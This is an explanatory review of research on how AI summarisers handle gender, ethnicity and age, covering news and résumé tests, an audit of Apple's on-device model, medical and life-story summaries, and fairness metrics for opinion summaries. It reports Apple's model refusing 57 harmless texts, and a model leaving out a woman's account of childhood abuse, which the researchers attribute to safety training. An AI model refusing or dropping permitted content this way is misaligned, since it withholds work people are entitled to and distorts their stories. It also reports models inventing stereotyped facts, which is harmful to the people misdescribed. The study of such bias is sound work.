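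Adjusting for the mix of words in the sources helped but didn't solve the problem, so Steen and Markert built their own test articles. They took 683 newswire documents and changed the first names, pronouns and titles to make 20 versions of each, with half the people male and half female. They then applied three main measures:

- Word-list bias compares the share of gendered words, such as "she" or "father", in the summaries with their share in the sources. If half of these words are female in the sources but only 40% are in the summaries, the score is 0.10.
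- Inclusion bias compares the odds that a man and a woman in the source will appear in the summary. If men appear 50% of the time (odds of 1) and women 40% (odds of two thirds), the ratio of the odds is 1.5. Subtracting 1, so that an unbiased model scores 0, gives 0.5.
- Hallucination bias concerns people who appear in the summary but not in the source. It measures how far their genders are from an even split. If 90% are men the score is 0.40, and if all are men it is 0.50, the maximum.

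Steen and Markert tested seven models, all versions of BART, Pegasus or Llama 2. None scored above 0.07 on word-list bias or 0.04 on inclusion bias. To check that the measures could detect bias, they told one Llama 2 model to focus on women, and its inclusion score rose to 0.71. On hallucination bias, however, all seven models favoured men, with scores from 0.31 to 0.44. The articles were old, and the models often filled in names of real men from their training data, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. These names reflected how male the news had been at the time.

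One BART model also wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, mostly about appointments to powerful posts, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. In one summary of an executive's appointment, it added that she was the company's first female executive, which the article did not say. Its summary of the male version of the same article did not mention gender. This is a case of ex-nomination, in which the group treated as the norm, here men, goes unnamed.

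*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares models across nine areas of use, applied the three measures to eight newer models. It used one male and one female version of each of the 683 articles and asked for one-sentence summaries, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Model | Word-list | Inclusion | Hallucination |
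|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 |
| Llama 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score for word-list bias and the worst possible score for hallucination bias. Larger models weren't reliably fairer, since Llama 3B did better than Llama 8B on all three measures. The differences in inclusion were small for every model. Even o4-mini's score of 0.088 is what a model would get by including one gender 52% of the time and the other 50%.

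*HALF* describes its hallucination column as a rate of invented names, but under Steen and Markert's formula it measures only the balance of genders among the invented people. Claude's score of 0.500 means that everyone it invented was of one gender. A model that invented one man in all its summaries would get the same score as one that invented 300, and *HALF* doesn't report how many people were invented. The score therefore can't show that Claude misled readers more often than Llama 3B, and Claude may rarely have invented anyone. Mekky and colleagues average the three measures into one summarisation score, which hides this problem. They also class news summarisation as a mild risk because readers can usually consult the original, but most people whose care files a model has summarised can't do so.

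### Ethnicity and age

Steen and Markert repeated their test with names typical of Black and white Americans. Six of the seven models showed no inclusion bias. The seventh, a version of BART, favoured people with Black-associated names (a score of 0.17).

The results for résumés were less reassuring. Seshadri and colleagues added names associated with Black and white men and women to résumés, and had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise each version five times. They compared properties that could sway a recruiter, such as how positive and readable each summary was, after checking with human resources staff that these mattered. Differences by gender were close to zero. Differences by race were significant in up to 20% of the statistical tests, and in about 17% on average for the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B. These are percentages of tests, not summaries, and they don't show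 how large the differences were. The researchers also added clubs, awards and volunteering that reflected an applicant's background, so some of the differences may have come from these details. They call the discrepancies "some but not considerable".

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested whether summaries remain biased after every demographic label is removed. Working with the Dutch employment and social security agency, they took 70 short texts, each with arguments for and against granting a request such as a loan or parole. They varied the person's age, gender and background, either by stating them or through a name, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarise every version twice, in English and Dutch. A program then masked the demographic words, and the model decided on the request from the masked summary. If the model had picked weaker arguments for a Turkish applicant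 or phrased them less warmly, the probability of approval should have fallen.

Changing the person's gender, age or ethnicity made little difference to the models' summaries. Of 64 comparisons with a 65-year-old European-American man, only one showed a significant difference, which favoured 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries. Chance alone would produce about three such results. The summaries' sentiment and length also differed little between groups. But when the same models made decisions directly from the full texts, with the labels visible, they favoured women, younger people and African Americans. In Dutch, on the ten requests where GPT-4o wasn't nearly certain of its answer, the probability of a yes was 19 percentage points higher for African Americans than for European Americans. Bias in a model's decisions is therefore poor evidence of bias in its summaries, even when both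 are based on the same material.

The masking limits what this result can rule out. The summary that introduced Amina Yusuf as "a refugee who arrived in 2009" might pass, because the program would remove the words that put her origins first. A model that mentioned ethnicity only for minorities could also pass. The source texts averaged about 120 words, compared with 200 to 500 for Rickman's care notes, so the models had little to omit.

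### Newer models

Gemma and Llama 3 are now more than two years old, and newer evidence mostly concerns recommendations rather than summaries. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays, adding a label for the patient's race or sex to otherwise identical prompts. All three models changed some recommendations. Claude, for example, gave Black patients a worse prognosis than white patients and Asian patients a better one. The shifts were statistically robust but tiny, with the largest under 6% of the distance between one category and the next. Newer models are therefore unlikely to be completely unaffected by such labels, but the study can't show whether they would still write "complex" more often for Mr Smith.

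*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examines summaries of interviews about people's lives. Psychology experts judged that two of three small open models summarised interviews with white people and women more faithfully than interviews with others. But each person told a different story, and the study didn't change race or gender while keeping the story the same, so some stories may have been harder to summarise.

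Evidence is also scarce for tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) describes the literature as "silent" on whether these tools draft notes faithfully and neutrally. A counterfactual test of such a tool would have to change the patient's gender in the conversation, and possibly the voice as well. The test is simpler for written case notes, and since Rickman published the code, a council could run it on its own records before choosing a model.

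## What do summaries add to, or leave out of, what a source says about a person?

A model can pass a counterfactual test and still misdescribe people. If a summariser dropped every speaker's profession, it would omit both Amina Yusuf's and Adam's, so comparing their two summaries would not reveal the omission. Only comparing a summary with its source reveals such losses, and it also catches additions, such as a motive or feeling the source never mentioned.

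### Whose ethnicity gets a mention

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on Apple's phones, tablets and computers, summarises notifications, messages and emails before the user opens them. It uses a language model with about 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, examined how this model handles ethnicity. The auditors invented 200 news stories and wrote four versions of each, which stated that the main character was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The model summarised every version ten times, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, so the test produced 8,000 summaries.

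The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53% of the time for white people, 64% for Black people, 86% for Hispanic people and 89% for Asian people. Any one of these summaries could be accurate, but a reader who sees many of them gets a distorted picture. Suppose that white men and Asian men each commit ten burglaries in a town, and the local newspaper states the burglar's ethnicity in all twenty reports. At the audit's rates, someone who reads only the summaries will see "Asian man" about nine times and "white man" about five times, and could easily conclude that most of the town's burglars are Asian. The same imbalance would appear in flattering stories, such as reports about ten white and ten Asian prize-winners.

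Leaving out labels also affects readers. The audit used equal numbers of stories about each group, and the model left out the ethnicity of 47% of the white people but only 11% of the Asian people. A person without a label was therefore about four times as likely to be white as Asian. Readers who get used to this will tend to picture a white man when they read "a man", and will see an Asian man as a departure from the norm. Crawford lists this effect as ex-nomination.

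The Decoder's description of whiteness as an "invisible default" in these summaries is a little strong, because the model kept the label "white" more than half the time. The rate for Black people was also much closer to the rate for white people than to the other two, so the model did not simply divide people into white and non-white. Still, only the person's ethnicity differed between the four versions of each story, and in most stories it should matter equally whatever it is. A fair summariser could mention ethnicity often or rarely, as long as the rate did not depend on the group. Dropping every label would achieve that, but it would ruin some stories. The one about the attack in the Florida bar, for example, makes no sense without the victim's race.

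AI Forensics found a similar difference in how the model named men and women. In summaries based on 200 real BBC headlines, it kept 80% of women's first names and 69% of men's. It more often referred to men by surname alone, which other research has linked to higher perceived status. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ethnicity, because the headlines were about different people. If the men included more presidents and prime ministers, whom readers recognise by surname, there could be a gap even if the model treated men and women alike.

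### Guesses presented as facts

Other parts of the audit looked for information that the model had made up. In the invented example "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was running late," either person could be late, and a summary should leave that open. AI Forensics built more than 70,000 texts with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of the summaries, the model assigned the pronoun to one of the two, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as treating "she" as the nurse and "he" as the surgeon.

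The second percentage applies only to the cases in which the model chose. Across all the ambiguous texts, the model made a stereotyped claim in about 52% (0.77 × 0.67), went against the stereotype in about 25%, and left 23% open. If each text paired a typically male job with a typically female one, a model that chose equally often but at random would have made a stereotyped claim in about 39% of cases. So stereotypes account for roughly 13 of the 52 percentage points, and the rest comes from the model choosing at all when the text was ambiguous.

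According to The Decoder, the model's choices closely matched the real share of women in each profession in the United States. Someone who had to guess who was late would do well to follow those shares. But the model wasn't asked to guess, and a reader of "Nurse running late" can't see that it did. A model that follows the workforce statistics will also usually be right about male surgeons and wrong about female ones, so it leaves out the women who defy the stereotype.

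A further 900 texts covered eight other traits, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. One text did not specify which of two clients had tested positive, but the summary attributed the result to the gay client. Another did not specify which of two panellists was unfamiliar with the topic, but the summary said it was the one with short stature. The model also linked a Syrian student to terrorism and described a pregnant job applicant as unfit for work.

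The model invented an association of this kind in 15% of cases, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype, so about 11% of all the texts led to a stereotyped association. AI Forensics ran the same texts through Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size. It invented associations in 6% of cases, and 59% of those followed a stereotype, so between 3% and 4% of all the texts led to a stereotyped association.

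If each text produced one summary, Apple's model made about 135 inventions and Google's Gemma about 54. The difference in how often they invented something, 15% against 6%, is then far too large to be chance. The difference in how often those inventions matched a stereotype, 72% against 59%, is less certain, because 54 inventions are too few to show that Gemma favoured stereotypes at all. Gemma did better mostly because it invented less often, which evidently doesn't require a large model. But inventing little isn't enough to make a summary good, since a system that copied the whole message would invent nothing.

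### The audited model and the one on the phone

AI Forensics sent its test texts to the model through an app it wrote using a software framework that Apple (2025) introduced to give other companies' apps direct access to the model. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, point out that this general-purpose model differs from the version Apple uses for its own summaries. Apple's version has an adapter, an extra component trained for one task, which outside developers cannot use. AI Forensics' figures therefore apply most directly to apps that other companies build on the framework and are only indirect evidence about Apple's own notifications, although The Decoder's article treats the two as the same. Outsiders can't tell from the developer's version whether the adapter removes the bias or leaves it untouched.

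Pandey and colleagues also tested how well the developer's version summarises ordinary emails, news and technical discussions. Of the summaries it produced, 86.2% stuck to the source, compared with 68.1% to 81.3% for three other small models. Another language model judged the summaries, and no people checked its judgments. Apple's model refused to summarise 57 of the 310 texts, all of them harmless, whereas the others refused none. On 110 questions that rested on a false assumption, such as a question about something that doesn't exist, it confidently made up an answer 69% of the time.

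These results suggest that the model is fairly faithful when a text contains the information the summary needs, and much less so when information is missing. This helps to explain the audit, because AI Forensics tested the model mostly on texts with missing information. AI Forensics acknowledged that its texts were "synthetic constructions" and that real messages might contain fewer ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider, a news site about Apple's products, called the pronouns the biggest flaw in the research.

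The objection is a good reason not to read 52% as the share of notifications that contain a stereotype, but it is a weaker challenge to the finding that the model's guesses lean towards stereotypes. Real messages may also be ambiguous more often than they seem. If a colleague writes "she's off sick again" in the middle of a conversation, both people know who she is, but a model given only the latest messages may lack the context to identify her. The test on ethnicity did not depend on ambiguity, though few real messages state anyone's ethnicity.

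News reports say the audit covered "more than 10,000" summaries, a figure that may exclude the 70,000 pronoun texts. The ethnicity test produced 8,000 summaries, and the 900 texts on other traits produced at least 900 more. If the model also summarised each of the 200 BBC headlines ten times, the total without the pronoun texts is at least 10,900. With the pronoun texts, the audit must have covered at least 78,900 summaries, even without counting the headlines.

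Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reported a reply from Apple. The company's AI principles include a promise to work to "avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases", but this is a general policy, not a response to the findings. The audit's percentages are for an older model. Apple has since announced its successor, AFM 3 Core, as part of a family of models it built with Google.

Both news sites also mentioned that Apple had switched off summaries for news apps. Apple did so after the BBC complained in December 2024 about a false notification that Luigi Mangione, the man arrested over the killing of an insurance executive, had shot himself. But 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that a later version of the iPhone's software restored these summaries, which happened before the audit. The feature therefore again covers the kind of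 text in which AI Forensics found the uneven labels.

### Age in medical summaries

Leaving out patients' ages can make a medical finding dangerous, because a drug that is safe for adults may harm a child. Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a medical question and combine their results. These reviews take a lot of work to write, so researchers have begun to try language models for parts of the process. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep track of patients' ages when doing this work.

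The researchers collected 44 published reviews, which together drew on about 1,200 studies. Fourteen reviews covered adults, 15 covered children and 15 covered people aged 60 or over. For each review, the researchers gave a model the abstracts (the short summaries at the start of scientific papers) of all the studies and asked it to write an abstract for the review. They then compared the age terms in the model's abstract, such as "children" or "adults aged 18–35", with those in the published one. A program matched terms that were close in meaning even if the wording differed.

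The comparison yields a Demographic Salience Score. With the weights that Aghaebe and colleagues chose, it comes down to

score = R − H − L

R is the share of the published abstract's age terms that the model kept. H is a penalty for age terms that match nothing in the abstract. L is a penalty for excessive length, so that a model can't score well by listing every age group. A perfect summary scores 1, and the researchers set any negative score to 0. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano summarised studies of children, for example, it kept 84% of the terms, received a penalty of 0.12 for unmatched terms and stayed within the length limit, so it scored 0.84 − 0.12 − 0 = 0.72.

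A single score can hide very different faults. Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, kept 97% of the age terms for children and still scored 0. It had added many unmatched terms and written almost twice as much as the limit allowed. Anyone who wants to know what a model left out should look at R on its own:

| Share of age terms kept | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
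| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

Despite the paper's title, these models mostly kept the terms for age. The main exception was Longformer, a system from 2020, which lost more than half of the terms for adults. But all three models kept the fewest terms when the patients were adults. Perhaps they treated adults as the default patient, much as Apple's model seems to have treated white people as the default person. Aghaebe and colleagues leave the cause open, and they tested for differences between models rather than between age groups. With about 15 reviews in each group, only Longformer's gap is large enough to be striking.

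If that explanation is right, the people at risk are those the studies excluded. An adult loses little when a summary says "patients" instead of "adult patients", but a child could be harmed if a doctor assumed the finding applied to everyone. Aghaebe and colleagues did not study medical decisions, and a doctor would normally look up a dose elsewhere, but someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that the studies had excluded children.

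The figures for added terms are harder to interpret because the researchers called a term a hallucination if the review's published abstract didn't contain it, even though the model was working from the abstracts of the individual studies. For example, when summarizing studies for a review of ways to help young adults stop smoking, a model mentioned prisoners. It may have made them up, or it may have found them in one of the studies and given them more prominence than the review did. The score counts both as hallucinations, although the first would be a false statement and the second a questionable choice of emphasis.

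Some of the published numbers also conflict. Under the paper's formula, the penalty for unmatched terms cannot exceed 1, but one of Qwen's penalties is 2.06, probably because the code divides by the number of terms in the published abstract instead of the number in the model's summary. For older adults, Longformer kept 95% of the terms and had a penalty of 0.07 whether or not the researchers told it the patients' age group. Its score should be 0.88 both times, but the paper reports 0.78 without that information and 0.88 with it, and counts the difference as an improvement.

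Telling a model that a detail matters does not reliably make it preserve that detail. In a second round, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions that named the population and asked the model to keep it in mind. Qwen then kept 93% of the terms for adults, up from 78%, but it also added more unmatched terms. GPT-4.1 Nano kept 62% of the terms for adults, down from 81%.

Standard measures of summary quality would not have revealed the problem. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, Longformer scored 0.80 for its summaries of studies on adults and 0.81 for those on children and older adults, although it kept twice as many age terms for the latter two groups. Age terms make up a tiny part of an abstract, so losing them barely affects the score.

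### Life stories

A program can check whether a summary keeps the words for a person's age or ethnicity, but a summary can keep all such words and still misrepresent the person. *Whose Story Gets Told?* gives the example of a Black interviewee who described growing up in Black communities with few positive encounters with white people. A model's summary turned this into a "hatred for white people", adding an emotion that fits a hostile stereotype to what had been a description of circumstances. Another man told of early success at school and then of addiction, which he connected with his family. In the summary, his whole life had revolved around addiction. The model added nothing here, but leaving out his school years and his family made addiction seem to define him rather than be something that had happened to him.

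The study used interviews from a long-running psychology project in which Americans talked about their lives. The researchers took 154 people's answers to one question, which asked them to imagine their life as a book and go through it chapter by chapter. The answers averaged about 3,000 words. Of the participants, 64% were women; 43% were Black and the rest were white. The interviews had never been online, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending the interviews to a company's servers, which excluded the most capable models, so they used three small open ones, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model summarised every interview five times in five to seven sentences, with a list of the person's core values.

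Psychologists who interpret interviews often publish a statement of their positionality, meaning how their own background may affect what they see in other people's stories. A model has no background of that sort to declare. The researchers therefore proposed a "positionality portrait", a chart for each model that records whose stories it changes most and in which direction. To make one, they scored each transcript and its summaries for features such as words about family, pleasant or unpleasant emotion, and the impression of warmth or competence. They then calculated how far the summaries had moved from the transcript:

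shift = 2(s − t) / (|s| + |t|)

Here t is the transcript's score and s is the average score of its summaries. If 2% of a woman's own words concern family but 3% of the words in her summaries do, the shift is 2 × (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. If the proportions matched, it would be 0. Dividing by the size of the scores lets the researchers compare topics that people mention often with topics they rarely mention. Most scores rose for everybody, probably because summaries are denser than long conversations. Whether the summaries portray groups differently therefore depends on whether scores rose more for some groups than for others.

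The summaries changed how interviewees came across in ways that differed by race and gender and partly matched familiar stereotypes. All three models increased the impression of warmth for Black men, and white men had the largest relative gains in competence. The summaries added more emphasis on leisure for white women than for Black women. But the interviewees had led different lives, so a model that exaggerated whatever was most prominent in each story could produce different shifts for two groups without responding to race or gender.

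A second test avoided this problem by keeping the interview the same. The researchers added one sentence to the instructions, such as "The interviewee is a Black man", and checked which core values appeared more or less often. With Llama 3.1 8B, the label made "hard work" more common for white men and less common for white women. With Llama 3.2 3B, "perseverance" became less common for Black women. All three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men with the label than without it.

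The researchers checked many values for four groups and three models and report no correction for the number of tests, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The result for Black men is more credible because it recurred in every model. It also matters to anyone who uses a model to analyse interviews, because telling the model who is speaking can change which values appear in the analysis.

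### Men's feelings and what the experts saw

The models changed men's emotional expression more than women's, a main finding that the researchers had not expected. Summaries made white men's stories sound more pleasant than the men's own accounts. The two Llama models' summaries of Black men used more words that suggest power and control. An audit designed only to find harm to women, the usual focus of research on gender bias, would have missed this.

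The reason for this is less clear. If the men in the study spoke less about their feelings, a model that wrote every life story in the same warm, uplifting tone would have changed theirs more, even without a separate stereotype about men. The models certainly wrote in such a tone, and the values they listed most often were "resilience", "family" and "personal growth". One woman said that her first training course overwhelmed her so much that she did not take the job, and that both her brothers had severe health problems. Llama 3.1 8B's summary mentioned neither. It described a "happy and relatively simple childhood" and a secretarial job in which she excelled, and added simplicity and contentment to her values.

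To check the automatic scores, three psychology students who worked with these interviews (one doctoral, two undergraduate) read eight of them in full and rated the summaries. The interviewees were two Black men, two Black women, two white men and two white women. The table shows the students' average accuracy ratings on a scale from 1 (incorrect details) to 4 (everything correct).

| Model | Black | White | Women | Men |
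|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

The paper says that two of the three models were more faithful to white interviewees, but the averages support this only for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's averages are equal, and the smaller Llama was more faithful to Black interviewees. The gap between women and men is more consistent. Depending on the model, raters found gender stereotypes in 25% to 33% of the summaries of men and 8% to 12% of the summaries of women. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people.

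Each figure in the table describes only four interviewees, so one man whose story was hard to condense could account for much of the gender gap. The raters gave the same score only 58% of the time. With a sample this small, the ratings can show that the automatic scores picked up something a careful reader also notices, but they can't establish how common it is. They give even weaker support to the paper's suggestion that larger models may be more biased, which relies on comparing models of 3 billion parameters with models of 7 or 8 billion.

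The researchers are also cautious about the automatic results. They write that many of the differences, though statistically significant, are "small shifts in numerical measures", and that some of the models may be "good enough" to use. They advise more care when the purpose is to compare experiences across racial groups or to study men's emotions. Their judgment seems right for averages, since a researcher who counts themes across 154 interviews can probably tolerate summaries that are slightly too warm. But an average reveals little about errors in individual summaries, such as the one that attributed a hatred of white people to an interviewee. Someone who reads only that summary has no way to correct it.

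The ratings do not measure omissions. The researchers dropped two questions about completeness because the students mistakenly believed that the summaries covered the entire interviews. They kept the written comments that still applied to the life chapters, in which students repeatedly complained that the models skipped or played down the gravest events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another summary mentioned a father's murder matter-of-factly. A woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, and her summary did not mention it. The researchers suspect that the cause is safety training, which teaches models to avoid disturbing material. If they are right, training meant to keep models from producing descriptions of abuse also led a model to omit the abuse this woman had chosen to speak about.

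## When many people's opinions are summarised, whose views survive?

A summary of hundreds of comments has room for only a few points, so it will leave out some people's views however well the model works. To test whether some groups' views are left out more than others', researchers label each source text with its author's group, then compare each group's share of the summary with its share of the source.

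### Proportional and equal shares

Suppose the council asks for views on the flood barrier and receives 100 comments, 70 from people in the town (group A) and 30 from farmers downstream (group B). A model condenses them into ten statements. Nine reflect comments from the town, and one reflects a comment from a farmer.

| | Town (A) | Farmers (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 70 | 30 |
| Statements in the summary | 9 | 1 |
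| Target under proportional representation | 7 | 3 |
| Target under equal representation | 5 | 5 |

Proportional representation requires each group to have the same share of the summary as it had of the source. Equal representation gives every group the same share, whatever its size. The farmers are underrepresented by both standards. They wrote 30% of the comments but got 10% of the summary, about a third of their original share (0.1/0.3). If the model had written seven statements for the town and three for the farmers, the summary would have been proportional, but equal representation would have required five statements each.

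Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, applied both standards to collections of tweets, along with a looser rule that American regulators use to check hiring for discrimination. Under this rule, a group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest rate for any group. In the barrier example, the model selected 9 of 70 comments from the town (12.9%) and 1 of 30 from the farmers (3.3%), so the farmers' rate was about a quarter of the town's.

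Dash and colleagues tested eight extractive algorithms, each of which picked 50 tweets from a collection. In one collection, on the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, men had written 44% of the tweets, so a proportional summary would have contained 22 by men. The algorithms' summaries contained between 16 and 30. Seven of the eight algorithms broke the 80% rule, underrepresenting women in five cases and men in two. With so few tweets, even picking at random would break the rule nearly half the time. The results therefore show that these algorithms did not protect a group's share, but they are weak evidence of a consistent bias against any group. In a collection on the 2016 US election, neutral tweets were the smallest group, at 7% of the source, and one algorithm selected none of them. Dash and colleagues declined to recommend one standard over the other because different uses may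 need different kinds of fairness.

### Tracing a summary back to its groups

An extractive algorithm picks whole tweets, so anyone can count how many came from each group, but a language model may blend ten comments into one new sentence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, proposed a way to score such summaries. They calculate how much of the source each group wrote, then estimate each group's share of the summary by comparing the summary with that group's texts. One version of this comparison counts shared words, and two use language models to compare meaning (BERTScore and BARTScore). They call a summary unfair if it under-represents any group relative to its share of the source, though the method also works with equal shares or any other target.

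If p is a group's share of the source, q its share of the summary and r the number of groups, their four metrics are:

- Binary Unfair Rate (BUR), the percentage of summaries in which at least one group has q < τp. The tolerance τ is normally 0.8, so a group may lose up to a fifth of its share.
- Unfair Error Rate (UER), the average shortfall per group, (1/r) Σ max(0, p − q). A group that gains counts as 0.
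- Area Under Curve (AUC), the average BUR over all values of τ from 0 to 1, for cases where nobody wants to commit to 0.8.
- Second-Order Fairness (SOF), the average distance between each group's shortfall and the mean shortfall. It is low if all groups lose about equally.

If all the comments on the barrier are equally long, the farmers have p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. Since 0.1 is less than 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, the summary counts as unfair. Its UER is (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1. It would be unfair at any tolerance above one third, so its AUC is 0.67. Its SOF is also 0.1, because SOF always equals UER with two groups and one summary, but SOF becomes useful over many summaries. When GPT-3.5 summarised tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, the average shortfall was 7.5 percentage points but SOF was only 0.17, because men's and women's tweets were underrepresented about equally often.

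Zhang and colleagues tested nine models of the time on six collections of reviews, tweets, debates and court hearings. On average across the three matching methods, 39% of GPT-4's summaries of Yelp reviews were unfair, compared with 75% for Amazon reviews and 97% for US Supreme Court hearings. These rates make the summaries seem more skewed than they were. The Amazon reviews came in sets of eight, grouped by star rating, so a single reviewer could be a whole group, and the summary counted as unfair if that one review lost more than a fifth of its share. A court hearing could have ten speakers, and GPT-4's average shortfall for the hearings was under five percentage points.

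Summaries written by people also scored badly. When Zhang and colleagues compared shared words, 68% of the human summaries of Yelp reviews were unfair, against 21% for GPT-3.5. For Amazon reviews the figures were 95% and 68%. The model also did better on BERTScore, but on BARTScore it produced unfair summaries slightly more often than people did, so it isn't clear that the model was fairer. The poor human scores still undermine the common practice of grading summaries by how closely they resemble one written by a person. They also raise doubts about proportional shares as a test of fairness, because someone who condenses eight reviews of a chair will write "comfortable" once, even if six reviewers mentioned it.

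### When people repeat one another

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, designed their measures in response to that doubt. Suppose the 70 people in the town make two points. Half say that the barrier saved their homes last winter, and half want the path along the top to stay open. The 30 farmers make six points, with five people behind each. A summary with seven statements for the town and three for the farmers is proportional, but it has to repeat the town's two points and drop half of the farmers' six. Another summary states each of the eight points once. It includes everybody's view, but the town has only 25% of the statements instead of 70%, so by the proportional standard it is badly unfair to the town.

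Li and colleagues proposed a measure called Equal Coverage, which compares how likely a comment from each group is to support a statement in the summary. They split the summary into simple statements, remove duplicates, and have a language model estimate whether each source text implies each statement. The score is the average gap between each group's coverage and that of all the texts together:

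EC = (1/K) Σ |c − cₖ|

Here K is the number of groups, cₖ is the probability that a random text from group k supports a random statement, and c is that probability across all texts. A score of 0 is fair.

| | Proportional summary | Summary with each point once |
|---|---|---|
| Statements for town and farmers | 7 and 3 | 2 and 6 |
| Statements left after removing duplicates | 5 | 8 |
| Coverage of the town's comments | 20% | 12.5% |
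| Coverage of the farmers' comments | 10% | 12.5% |
| Equal Coverage score | 0.05 | 0 |

In the first summary, each comment from the town supports one of the five remaining statements, but half of the farmers' comments support none. In the second, every comment supports exactly one of the eight statements. The two approaches therefore rank the summaries in opposite orders.

Equal Coverage doesn't check whether readers can tell how common each view is. Someone who reads eight points, six of them from farmers, may conclude that most people are unhappy with the barrier. Li and colleagues answer that a model can write "most residents" or "a few farmers", so a group's weight doesn't have to depend on how many sentences it gets. That works only if the model includes such phrases and uses them accurately.

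The researchers tested whether Equal Coverage or proportional representation better matched people's judgement. They took 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures disagreed and asked three people to rate each one. The ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8. The researchers' own test found this difference significant, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers had also told the raters to begin by listing all the unique opinions, which encourages people to ignore repetition.

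A second measure, Coverage Parity, averages over- and under-representation across all of a system's summaries, so it detects only consistent bias. It would detect the bias if nearly all the summaries favoured complaints, but not if half favoured complaints and half favoured praise, because the errors would cancel out even though each summary was lopsided. Consistent bias is closer to what representational harm means, since readers get the same distorted picture from most of the summaries.

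On this measure, all 13 models that Li and colleagues tested over-represented negative product reviews. All 13 also over-represented left-leaning tweets, but ten over-represented right-leaning news articles, so a simple political bias can't explain both results. The imbalances were small. Scores for reviews ranged from 0.008 to 0.022, compared with 0.008 for sentences picked at random. Most models also favoured whichever opinion was already more common, which bears more directly on minorities. Claude 3 Haiku's coverage of positive reviews was 6.5 percentage points below average when most reviews of a product were negative, and its coverage of negative reviews was 2.9 points below average when most were positive.

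The best model to choose depends on the measure. Gemma 2 27B did best on Equal Coverage and Llama 2 70B on Coverage Parity. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model named in the paper's abstract, was first on neither but had the best average across the two.

A summary can be accurate and still cover little of its source. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) collected ten articles on each of 245 news stories and listed questions that the articles answered differently. Human raters judged about 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries faithful to the articles, but the summaries included only 37% of the differing answers. GPT-4 could not take in all ten articles at the time, so it worked from a few sentences of each. A version of GPT-3.5 that could read the full articles did no better, at 36%.

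### What 4,500 people thought of the summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of public opinion on a much larger scale. The researchers put ten questions to 3,000 people in the United States, 300 for each question. Five were two-sided policy questions on subjects such as tariffs and refugees, and five were open questions on subjects such as tipping and how AI had changed people's lives. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from batches of the answers.

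Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six to each. Every rater first wrote down an opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- representativeness, or how well it reflected the rater's own view
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- neutrality, or how balanced it was
- policy approval, or whether the rater would want policymakers to use it.

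The researchers call the resulting dataset DeliberationBank. None of the raters had written the comments behind the summaries, so their scores measure whether a summary also represents the views of people who didn't write those comments. A government running a consultation would want to know that, but the scores don't measure whether the summary kept what a particular contributor wrote.

Hiring thousands of raters is expensive, so many researchers use language models as judges instead. The DeliberationBank team gave models the same summaries and the raters' written opinions, and asked them to predict the raters' scores. The correlation between predicted and actual scores never exceeded 0.4 on any dimension, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The team then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings. On the remaining 900, its average correlation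 with the raters' scores was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

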